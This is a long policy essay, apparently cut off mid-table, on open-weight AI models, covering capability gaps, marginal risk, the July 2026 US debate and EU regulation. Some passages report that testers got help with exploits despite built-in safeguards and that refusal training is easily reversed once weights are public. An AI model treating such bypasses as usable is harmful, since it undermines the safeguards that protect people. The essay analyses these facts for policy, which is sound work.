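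All these figures describe models that need powerful servers. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Home users have to run a smaller or compressed model. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models that fit on one high-end gaming card, costing under $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

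Models that run on home computers are approaching the capability of earlier frontier models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best model's score on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis rose from 10 to 47. This suggests that the same laptop can now do many things it could not do two years earlier. The article describes the rise as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but a model that scores 20 on such an index isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 10.

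A criminal group that can rent servers can therefore run models a few months behind the best closed ones, while the models a person can run on a good laptop are probably further behind. A law that treats all local use alike would put both users in the same category.

### Do built-in safeguards last?

AISI's tests give some idea of how much protection the training in open models provides. Its testers used GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for tasks that a cautious model might decline, and the safeguards barely hindered them. V4 Pro occasionally refused, mainly when a task involved reverse engineering, but the testers still got its help. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was similar. The model's safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison.

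Both organisations tested how the models behave, not how well their safeguards resist deliberate removal. But if a safeguard barely slows a tester on the unmodified model, there is little left to remove. AISI adds that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse refusal training. Training an open-weight model to refuse more firmly may still prevent accidents and discourage casual misuse, but its developer should not expect this to stop a skilled person with bad intentions.

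A safeguard might last longer if the model never learned the dangerous material. A model trained to refuse questions about dangerous viruses still contains the knowledge, so removing the refusal exposes it. If the knowledge was never there, an attacker has to supply it, which takes expertise and data. In a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website about the company's position on open weights, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in a modular way, but said only that such methods may be promising. They would suit biology better than hacking, because much of the skill used in hacking is ordinary programming, which developers will not want to leave out.

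### Marginal risk

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, studied whether the government should restrict open weights. It organised its report around **marginal risk**, which is the extra danger from publishing a model, compared with what people can already do with other models, search engines and books. Suppose criminals have a 10% chance of breaking into a hospital's network with existing tools and a 12% chance with a newly published model. The marginal risk of publishing it is 2 percentage points.

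Farahany uses the NTIA's inquiry as a class exercise, asking students to defend all three of the options it considered. The NTIA chose a middle course. It did not recommend restrictions on the models then available, but wanted the government to keep gathering evidence and be ready to act.

The idea is useful because it stops people from blaming a model for repeating what is already in a library. But the answer depends heavily on what officials compare the model with. If they compare each new open model with the previous one, every release looks almost harmless. Ten releases that each add 2 percentage points would raise the hospital's risk from 10% to 30%, even though no single developer added much.

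A comparison with closed models can also mislead by understating the risk from published weights. GLM-5.2 is worse at hacking than Claude, but it could still give criminals something new, because a criminal who uses Claude has to get past filters and avoid a ban. AISI therefore looks at when today's best hacking abilities might become available "without the same safeguards".

This has shifted part of the debate from whether open models add risk to how much warning defenders get. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies the same reasoning to the risk of AI takeover. It argues that if the best closed models stay about six months ahead and are well behaved, they will have that long to warn people and help them prepare. The post is neutral about open weights and argues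 that there is little reason to spend political effort on banning them now.

How useful six months would be depends on what people have to do in that time. A software company can often fix a flaw within days, though its customers may be slow to install the fix. Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per release. A warning helps Firefox's developers because they could respond by delivering fixes faster.

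Biological attacks are harder to defend against. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine campaign takes years even in the best case. If he is right, a six-month lead would not be enough, and the marginal risk of publishing such a model could be very large.

### The case for holding back dangerous models

A developer that keeps a model closed by mistake can publish its weights later, but it cannot undo publication. This gives a cautious developer a good reason to wait when tests are inconclusive, even if the model is probably safe. The reason is much weaker for a small model that summarises documents, because any unexpected harm would be limited.

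Delay has drawbacks, however. The signatories of the Nvidia letter argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable abilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* gives the example of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

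Papadatos's point is persuasive for organisations like hospitals, which rarely have staff to build defences around a new model, but less so for Hugging Face, which has such staff. Defenders can also use closed models, and Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected partners for defence. This helps a large American bank more than a small foreign one, which may not be selected, or may lose access if the US government issues another order like the one in June.

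Withholding a model's weights also achieves less if another developer publishes a similar model soon afterwards. It may still delay public access by several months, which could be valuable if defenders use the time.

### The case for publishing

Running a model on one's own machine can keep information away from people who would misuse it. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident planning the next day's protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, and her government might obtain them through a legal request or a spy. If she uses a local model, nobody else receives them. Gladstein has spent two years helping the Human Rights Foundation train activists to use AI. The activists have built online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents,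 and ways to communicate when the internet is down.

Gladstein adds that closed models generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people, whereas anyone can download open weights. A company can also close a dissident's account because a government objects, but nobody can cut off access that way to a model stored on a laptop.

The essay goes too far when it calls open weights the only way for a dissident to use AI safely. Apple's sealed servers also hide requests from the company's staff, although users have to trust Apple's hardware and own one of its devices. A local model doesn't protect someone whose laptop the police seize, or whose AI agent sends revealing searches over the internet. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the agents that activists need. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and the censorship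 that testers found in DeepSeek's weights would be a serious handicap for a Chinese dissident.

For businesses, the main advantages of open weights are price and independence. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) reports that three companies provide about 88% of the AI that American enterprises use through APIs. Its author works for Reflection, one of the companies that signed the Nvidia letter, but the concern about dependence is reasonable, because customers without an alternative would have to pay more if those three raised their prices. AISI found that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not get as far.

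Researchers need weights to study the calculations inside a model. If they can only send it questions, they have to guess why it answered as it did. AISI's Model Transparency team depends on access to weights, even though AISI also warns about the risks of publishing them.

### Tests that anyone can repeat

Suppose a newspaper reports that a model gives worse career advice to people with foreign names. If the model is Kimi K3, its developer Moonshot or a rival newspaper can download the same file, check its fingerprint, and run the same test in 2029. A company that offers its model only through its own service may have changed or withdrawn it by then. The company could say it had fixed the problem, and nobody else could find out whether the problem had existed. AISI lists this stability among the benefits of open weights, which give users "a dependable base that providers can't change or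 deprecate".

A published model is easier to audit than a hosted one in that the examiner does not need the developer's cooperation. AISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro without using the developers' own services. Published weights also help when developers tune their models to public tests. If researchers write a new test after a model's release, the developer cannot have trained the published copy on its questions.

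The result applies only to the file the examiner tested, run with the same settings. A bank that fine-tunes K3 has a different model, and its customers would need someone to test that version. Attackers can also use the same access to look for weaknesses.

The Nvidia letter argues more broadly that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while open ones let many people find faults and develop protections, as happened with open-source software. Amodei doubts that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop. Both views could be partly right. Maintainers of open-source software can fix a flaw and expect most users to want the update, but if researchers find that an open model will help design a weapon, people who want that help will refuse the fix.

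### The argument of July 2026

Kimi K3 made this long-running debate politically urgent. In the week before Moonshot published the weights, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open models. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of training K3 by distilling Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

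The Nvidia letter, dated 24 July, urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also asked for more computing power for startups and researchers and public investment in shared datasets and testing tools. The signatories defended distillation as a common way to improve models and wanted narrower laws against unlawful copying.

OpenAI and Google signed the letter a few days late. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published on 22 July, had described OpenAI as sharing Anthropic's critical view of open models. It also reported that critics, including David Sacks, warned that stricter scrutiny could lead to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from smaller rivals. By 29 July, Anthropic was the only leading developer that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

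Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous abilities a public good. He thought banning American businesses from using open-weights models would not address the problem, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has. That danger does not depend on whether the weights are public, and the worst model might be one that China trained secretly for its army.

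Amodei proposed stricter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. He accepted that the tests would have to be global, and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

Both companies have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and, according to Gladstein, has bought Hugging Face. Anthropic sells access to closed models and has released no open ones. Their arguments still deserve an answer, and both companies agree that a blanket ban would be a mistake.

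The disagreement is mostly about the tests. Masnick (2026) argues in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes such models good. This is an exaggeration for small models, which Amodei would exempt, but Masnick has a point about the most capable ones. If a closed model fails a test on biological weapons, its developer can add a filter and try again. An open developer can't rely on a filter that users can leave out, so it may have to retrain the model or keep it closed. A closed model could therefore pass the same test that an open model with identical abilities fails. That seems justified if the ability is dangerous enough, but lawmakers should acknowledge that they would be licensing the publication of weights.

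The tests would also have to come before publication. AISI planned to test K3 after Moonshot had released the weights, too late for an alarming result to stop the release. The White House had a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed models for hacking risk, but The Next Web reported in August that it did not yet cover open models. Open models were therefore getting less review before release, even though developers cannot repair them afterward.

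Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which the results of a risk assessment determine how openly a developer may release a model. They found no commonly adopted standard for making that decision. A tiered system might not be very burdensome, since Moonshot chose to offer K3 as a service for more than a week before publishing the weights. Independent testers could have used that time, or a longer period, to examine the model.

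### What a ban would need

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open weights would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own technology. "Ban" could refer to at least five different laws.

| What the law would forbid | Who would have to comply | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
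| Publishing weights | American developers | Models that foreign developers publish |
| Distributing weights | Hugging Face and similar sites | Foreign sites, and copies that people pass to each other |
| Hosting open models | American cloud companies | Foreign hosts and people's own machines |
| Using open models in business | American companies, including those unaware that a product contains one | Criminals and people at home |
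| Possessing weights | Everyone | Hidden copies, unless the police searched private computers |

The first three laws would be practical to enforce because they depend on a few companies. Together they would make open models less convenient and probably reduce casual misuse. They would do little against a criminal group that downloads K3 from a foreign site and runs it on a foreign server. The last law could reach that group's American members, but enforcing it would require surveillance that few supporters of a ban would defend.

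Any of these laws would also have to define which models it covers. A ban on all open weights would include harmless models that fit on a phone. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would need regular revision, and officials would have to decide how much somebody must change a banned model before it counts as a new one. Any such law would also depart from current law, since US export rules exempt published weights and the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties.

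Restricting open weights would affect digital sovereignty differently in different countries. The United States has several leading closed developers, so its companies could still choose among domestic suppliers. A country with no such developer would lose the models it can run for itself and become more dependent on American or Chinese services. It might reasonably accept the security risk of open weights to avoid that.

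### Free speech and licensing

An American law against publishing weights would face a constitutional challenge. In the 1990s, the State Department refused Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, an export licence to publish an encryption program. According to a Lawfare essay, a federal district court ruled that the program's source code was speech, like the academic paper that described it. The licence requirement was therefore an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that makes people get the government's permission before they speak.

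A developer could argue that weights deserve the same protection, but the court's reasoning depended partly on people being able to read source code, and they can't read weights in the same way. A second Lawfare essay supports the developer, arguing that language models are models of expression and have a clear claim to be pure speech. The government would then have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. The essay acknowledges that this is contestable.

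The developer's comparison of model weights to source code seems somewhat weak. Bernstein published his code partly to explain an idea to other mathematicians, but a reader can learn very little from a file of weights alone. However, a model's outputs can express a point of view, and a government that could block publication for any reason might block models whose outputs criticise it.

This is why Vagle's proposal to build First Amendment protections into any licensing system makes sense even while the legal status of weights is unsettled. American courts have allowed officials to review films before release only if the officials decide quickly, a judge promptly reviews the decision, and the government bears the burden of proof. A licence for weights could work similarly. For example, a testing agency might have 30 days to show that a model gives substantial help with biological weapons,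 and the developer could publish the weights if the agency failed. The June order against Anthropic had none of these protections.

### China's choice

American law can't control whether Chinese companies keep publishing weights, and Beijing's policy is unsettled. On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as an endorsement of open models. Webster points out that Xi also demanded "security and controllability" in the same speech, and that the phrase about openness comes from a 2017 plan that predates modern language models. A week later, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology that would cover open weights.

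Webster is confident that the Chinese government could stop such releases. It allowed DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials presumably thought the risks acceptable. Open models have put Chinese technology into products around the world and attracted investors to Chinese startups. They also let foreign companies supply the computing power that Chinese developers lack because of US chip controls.

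Webster thinks dissidents are unlikely to change Beijing's mind. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to use platforms that verify identity and monitor posts, even if they run a model locally. This limits Gladstein's argument in the country where it might seem most important. An activist in China can plan a protest privately with a local model, but still has to tell people about it. Gladstein's argument is stronger in countries with less thorough surveillance, and for work a person can do alone, such as analysing leaked documents.

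Webster thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to persuade officials to restrict open models. If Beijing stopped new releases, people could keep using K3, but American companies that wanted newer open weights would need other suppliers. Amazon could be one, though in Raschka's December comparison its Ergo model trailed the best closed models by almost twice as long as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro did.

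## How European Union law treats products, cloud services and open models

A company in Europe could build Kimi K3 into a program that customers install on their own servers, or offer the model through a website. The European Union's product-security law generally covers the program but not the website. The EU's AI Act treats the two much more alike, although the same lawmakers adopted both laws within about four months of each other in 2024.

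### Products and the servers behind them

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is meant to reduce security flaws in hardware and software and make manufacturers fix those that remain. It covers "products with digital elements", such as smart locks, laptops and phone apps. The legal definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*, includes a product's "remote data processing solutions", so a manufacturer is responsible for some of the servers behind a product as well as the part the customer buys.

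Remote processing counts as part of the product only if it takes place at a distance, the manufacturer designed the software for it (or had someone do so under its responsibility), and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. For example, if a company sells a lock that owners can open from their phones, the company's server that passes the command to the lock is part of the product. The company's online shop is not, because the lock works without it.

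These conditions prevent a manufacturer from avoiding its duties by moving a function from the device to a server. According to the Act's introduction, the manufacturer should secure the whole product, whether data processing happens on the user's device or remotely.

Third-party servers often do not count as part of the product. *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025), a paper by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argues that the definition of remote data processing excludes general-purpose cloud services that their provider did not develop for the particular product. Even the manufacturer's own servers may be only partly included. Sorena's *Remote data processing solutions* describes a banking app example from the European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026, in which the interface that the app communicates with can be part of the product, but a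 separate system that keeps the bank's ledger is not. The bank still has to consider whether a weakness in the ledger system could endanger the app.

The Commission published its final guidance on 27 July 2026. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* reports that the guidance requires all three conditions to be met. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects enforcement authorities to rely on it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

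Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, including flaws in products they sold before that date. They have 24 hours to give an early warning and 72 hours to follow it with more detail, and their final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). They include handling security flaws for at least five years, unless customers will probably use the product for less time.

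A large change to a product can also require a new security assessment. A small security fix does not require one, but a new feature may if it gives attackers more ways in. For example, a manufacturer that updates a local chatbot so that it can delete files and send email would probably have to assess it again.

### Cloud services under NIS2

A chatbot that people open in a browser is usually not a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the final guidance treats a downloaded app as a product, but not software that customers only access remotely. Cloud services fall under a different law, the NIS2 Directive of 2022, which requires medium-sized and large providers to manage security risks across their networks. It covers companies that rent out servers and companies that offer finished software online, so it probably covers most large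 AI developers that sell access to their models in Europe.

Some companies have duties under both laws. For example, the Cyber Resilience Act requires a large lock manufacturer that also sells cloud storage to secure the server that opens its locks, and NIS2 requires it to secure its cloud business.

A five-person company with a browser-only chatbot will probably fall under neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor NIS2, which generally excludes small cloud providers. If the company sells the same chatbot as an app, the Cyber Resilience Act applies regardless of the company's size. This difference is hard to justify on security grounds when both versions send every question to the same server. The Commission proposed targeted amendments to NIS2 in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU Commission’s new guidance to push Cybersecurity Resilience Act*.

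Both laws are designed to protect systems from attackers, not to make a company look for customers who misuse its model, as Anthropic does with Claude.

### Open-source software and its stewards

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to open-source software only if somebody supplies it commercially. A volunteer who publishes a free program has no duties under the Act, and neither does a person who contributes code to someone else's program. But a company can act commercially without charging for the program, for example if it uses the program to sell other services or requires users to hand over personal data for unrelated purposes.

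The Act recognises **open-source software stewards** as a category between volunteers and manufacturers. Stewards are organisations, such as foundations, that give long-term support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws in software it helps develop. It does not have to put the software through the assessment that a manufacturer's product needs, and it may not use the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements.

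A site such as Hugging Face does not become a distributor just by hosting open-source files. The company that builds the software into a product it sells is mainly responsible. It has to check the component, for instance by looking at its history of security updates, searching public databases of known flaws or running its own tests. If the company finds a flaw, it must fix it in its own product and tell the component's maintainers.

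This system suits ordinary code better than model weights. The Act defines open-source software by its source code, so weights raise the same difficulty as under the US vehicle rule. The suggested checks also fit weights poorly. A public database may list a bug in the program that runs DeepSeek's model, but it probably won't list the model's tendency to obey instructions hidden in an email. A company would have to test the model to find that weakness.

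It is also unclear how the Act would classify Moonshot, which gives away Kimi K3's weights and sells online access to the same model. The free weights might count as advertising for the paid service, which would make their publication commercial.

### One set of duties for APIs and downloads

The AI Act distinguishes between models and systems. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) compares a model to an engine and a system to the car built around it. The Act attaches duties to general-purpose models because of what they can do, and to high-risk systems because of their purpose.

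The AI Act's rules usually do not depend on where the computation happens. The Act's introduction, reprinted with Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, lists APIs, direct downloads and physical copies among the ways to place a general-purpose model on the market. Developers have the same duties whether they charge for a model or give it away, apart from an exemption for some open models. LexBlog reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, the rules for AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product apply whether the AI is built into the product or provided as a remote service.

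The Act also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use their system's output, according to the text on the Emerging Technology Observatory's site, so a developer cannot avoid it by keeping its servers abroad. If a recruiter in Lyon receives a ranking of job applicants from a server in Virginia, the Act applies to the company that supplies the ranking.

### Who keeps the logs

The rule on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records should help people notice when a system becomes dangerous and monitor how it works. Systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result.

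A laptop program needs this logging ability as much as a cloud service does, but the duty to keep the logs depends on who controls them. Under the rule quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, providers (the companies that supply systems) must keep logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", usually for at least six months. A similar rule covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

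If an employer ranks job applicants with a hosted tool, the provider normally holds the logs and must keep them, but if the tool runs entirely on the employer's computers, the employer must keep them. The law assigns this duty correctly without having to define "cloud" or "local", and the rule also works for a hybrid tool because each company keeps the logs it controls.

The limit can still leave an investigator with too little evidence. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 12* notes that a deployer cannot keep logs that a cloud provider holds and refuses to share. An employer that wants to defend its decisions should therefore insist on a contract that gives it access to the logs. A service that deletes everything, as Apple's sealed servers do, could run a high-risk system only if another part of the system recorded the necessary events.

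These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law from July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

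### The exemption for open models

Developers of general-purpose models ordinarily have four main duties. They must prepare technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

Article 53 of the Act, included in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), waives the first two duties for open models. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences limited to research or non-commercial use. Qualifying developers outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative in the EU.

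The exemption makes sense for documentation, because people who have the weights can examine the model themselves. The two remaining duties cover copyright and training data, where an exemption would make less sense because nobody can tell from the weights which books the developer used.

The exemption does not apply to a model that poses systemic risk, which the law presumes when the computation used to train the model exceeds a set threshold. The developer then has all four duties and must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Publishing the weights is no substitute for these measures, because it does not make a model that helps people build weapons any safer.

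Some of the extra duties are hard to apply to an open model. Protecting the weights from theft achieves little once the developer has published them. The developer also has no logs to search for serious incidents, so it has to rely on news reports and voluntary reports from users. Testing, however, is as useful for an open model as for a closed one if the developer does it before publication.

The Act has a separate exemption for open-source systems, but it does not cover high-risk uses, prohibited practices or the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. For example, an employer that chooses an open-source hiring tool must still follow the rules on hiring tools.

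The Act's requirement for written agreements could also cause trouble for open developers. A company that supplies a high-risk system must have an agreement with its model's supplier covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. The Act exempts the makers of free tools and components from this, but not the makers of general-purpose models, and the Digital Omnibus added fines for breaches. Moonshot cannot negotiate with every company that downloads K3. It could perhaps attach standard terms to the download, but the Act doesn't make clear whether that would be enough.

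### A ban that takes account of control

From 2 December 2026, the Digital Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such material, and systems that can easily produce it and whose providers have not taken reasonable steps to prevent that.

How a provider can reasonably respond to misuse depends partly on the system's architecture. The introduction to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) suggests that a provider with "effective control" over a system, for instance through a website, could follow up and report misuse. When people get round the safeguards, a provider must respond in a way that is reasonable given its "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)".

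Suppose users discover a phrase that makes an image generator undress people in photographs. A company that runs the generator on its own servers can block the phrase that day and look for the accounts that used it. If it had published the weights, it could only release a corrected version and warn the sites that host the old one. Those steps would probably be enough to comply with the law for the open developer, but not for the company that runs the generator on its own servers.

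Developers might publish weights to reduce their later duties, but the ban limits this by also applying to the release itself. A developer breaks the law by releasing a generator without reasonable safeguards if people can produce the images without significant technical changes to the model. One safeguard the law suggests is cleaning the training data, which is more useful here than a filter that users can leave out.

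### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

The Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. It has been able to enforce this power since 2 August 2026. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to EduVerse's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Developers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to meet their duties under the Act.

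The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not repeat this condition for a recall, even though a recall is more drastic. Any measure must still be "necessary and appropriate", and a court would probably expect strong evidence for a recall.

Developers have more protection under EU law than Anthropic had in June, when a private letter from the US Commerce Department took effect immediately. The Commission may hold talks with the developer before ordering a withdrawal, and can make the developer's promises binding instead. Developers also have the procedural rights in the EU's general product enforcement law, according to a passage reproduced by Springlex. These rights normally include at least ten working days to respond, except in an emergency.

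All three measures are practical for a hosted model. Anthropic could restrict a model by removing a dangerous feature for European users, withdraw it by refusing new European customers, and recall it by ending existing European customers' access. To let users in the United States keep using the model, it would have to sort people by location, which is easier than sorting them by nationality. Some users in Europe would get around the block with a VPN.

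A closed model in a customer's isolated data centre is harder to recall. The developer can't delete the copy, but it knows who has it and can end the licence. Most companies would probably comply, since they would otherwise be running a recalled model without permission.

If the developer has published the weights, it can take down its own download page and ask other sites to remove their copies. This would restrict or withdraw the model only in a limited sense, and a recall could amount to little more than a public notice asking people to delete their files.

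That might still satisfy the law. EduVerse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the Act's definition of the recall of an AI system, which is a measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return or the disabling of its use. A developer that made a serious effort could argue that it had complied even if thousands of copies remained. But this definition covers systems, and the Act doesn't separately define the recall of a model, so the Commission would have to explain what it expected.

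The authorities can also order companies to withdraw AI systems, including those built on someone else's model. If the Commission considered K3 too dangerous, for example, national authorities could act against a Polish company that offered a K3 chatbot. But they would have to show that each chatbot was itself dangerous or broke the rules, and their orders would not affect a person who ran K3 at home.

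For open models, the time before publication therefore matters most. The Act's introduction acknowledges that compliance measures "may be more difficult to implement" after an open release, and gives this as a reason for developers to contact the Commission early. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the threshold for systemic risk, but they don't need permission to publish. The Commission could learn in March that a developer was training a powerful open model, and the developer could publish the weights in June, before the Commission had finished its evaluation.

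Implementing rules that the European Union adopted in 2026 cover how the Commission evaluates AI models. The Commission can request access through an API or by other means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts. If a model's weights are published, the Commission can start evaluating it without requesting access.

### An assistant with a cloud fallback

Suppose a Belgian company sells an assistant for office laptops. A small open model on the laptop handles easy requests. The assistant sends harder ones to the company's server, which forwards them to Claude through Anthropic's API. The company advertises the assistant for ranking job applicants, and an employer in Lyon buys it.

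Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the installed program is a product, and the Belgian company is its manufacturer. The company's server is part of the product, because the company wrote the server's software and the assistant cannot handle hard requests without the server. Claude is probably not part of the product, since Anthropic developed it for customers in general. The Belgian company has 24 hours to send a warning if attackers exploit a flaw in its server, while Anthropic has to deal with any break-in to its own servers under NIS2.

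Under the AI Act, the Belgian company is the provider of a high-risk system and the employer is its deployer. The table applies once the postponed duties have started, and if the small model's developer only publishes weights.

| Party | Cyber Resilience Act or NIS2 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian company | Secures the program and its own server, supplies updates, reports exploited flaws | Meets the rules for high-risk systems, keeps the logs on its server |
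| Developer of the small open model | Probably few or no duties, unless it makes money from the model | Copyright policy and training summary, plus an agreement with the Belgian company |
| Anthropic | Secures its cloud service under NIS2 | All the duties for a model with systemic risk, plus an agreement with the Belgian company |
| Employer in Lyon | None from buying the assistant | Uses the system as instructed, keeps the logs on its laptops |
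| Somebody who uses the assistant at home for private purposes | None | None |

A rejected applicant might ask an authority to investigate. The employer should have the record if the laptop produced the ranking, and the Belgian company should have a record of what its server sent and received if Claude produced it. Anthropic may also have logs, but the rule on keeping them applies to the provider of the hiring tool, not the supplier of its model. If the assistant ranked some applicants on the laptop and others through Claude, the investigator will need both the employer's and the Belgian company's records, and those applicants may not have been treated equally.

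If the Belgian company had sold a general assistant and the employer had decided on its own to use it for hiring, the employer could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on far more duties. The Belgian company would have to help the employer with documents and testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system.

A national authority would supervise the Belgian company's assistant. If Anthropic had built both the assistant and its model, the Commission's AI Office would generally supervise it, because the Digital Omnibus made the Office responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the model.

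If the Belgian company later replaced the installed program with a website, the Cyber Resilience Act would not cover the new version, but the company would still have to fix flaws in the copies it had sold. Its duties under the AI Act would hardly change, except that it would have to keep all the assistant's logs, because they would now be on its own server.

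## Arguments for and against using architecture as the legal trigger

The Cyber Resilience Act treats architecture as a reason to regulate, while the AI Act mostly does not. Lawmakers writing new AI rules could follow either approach or combine them.

### Four answers

Lawmakers could regulate a model based on what it can do, regardless of where it runs. Dario Amodei, for example, proposes compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. A model that can help someone make a virus more dangerous can do so whether it runs on a rented server or a workstation. Most existing rules of this kind rely on training-compute thresholds. Ansari calls work by Erben and colleagues the most detailed defence of these thresholds, although they too regard enforcement after training as an open problem.

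Another answer is to regulate only uses and harms. A fraudster who clones a voice commits fraud whether the model runs in a data centre or on a phone, so the state can punish the fraud without regulating the model. The Nvidia letter is close to this position, since it opposes early restrictions on open models but accepts narrow laws against unlawful copying. Canada's government applies a preventive version of this approach to itself. According to Sokhansanj, federal agencies must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an AI-based policy into effect. The assessment covers how the system would affect people and whether its procedures are fair.

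Architecture could also be the legal trigger, so that a duty applies because a system runs on a server or accepts commands from its supplier. The US connected-vehicle rule does this for cars. Besides raising worries about spying and remote interference, its supporters can argue that inspectors can find a radio more easily than they can measure a capability. The nearest equivalent for AI is the Remote Access Security Act, under which a company could need a licence because a foreign customer uses a chip over a network.

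The last answer is to keep capability or use as the trigger, but use architecture to determine which duties apply and to whom. The EU's rule on logs works this way: a hiring tool's purpose triggers the duty, and whoever controls the logs must keep them. Ansari similarly argues that training thresholds are a useful first filter but don't govern what happens once people start using a model. The paper sets out the architectural conditions under which other tools have to take over.

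### One model in three deployments

Suppose a company trains a model that is good at finding flaws in software and sells access to it through an API. A phone maker puts a compressed copy in its assistant, which sends harder requests to the full model on the phone maker's servers. The company also publishes the weights, and somebody runs them on a workstation at home. In each deployment, a user wants help breaking into a clinic's network and locking its patient records for ransom.

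The table shows what each answer would require and how an authority would discover a breach. The entry for the architecture trigger is based on a hypothetical law that would require anyone who runs a model on a server for other people to look for misuse.

| Answer | API | Phone with cloud fallback | Weights on a workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
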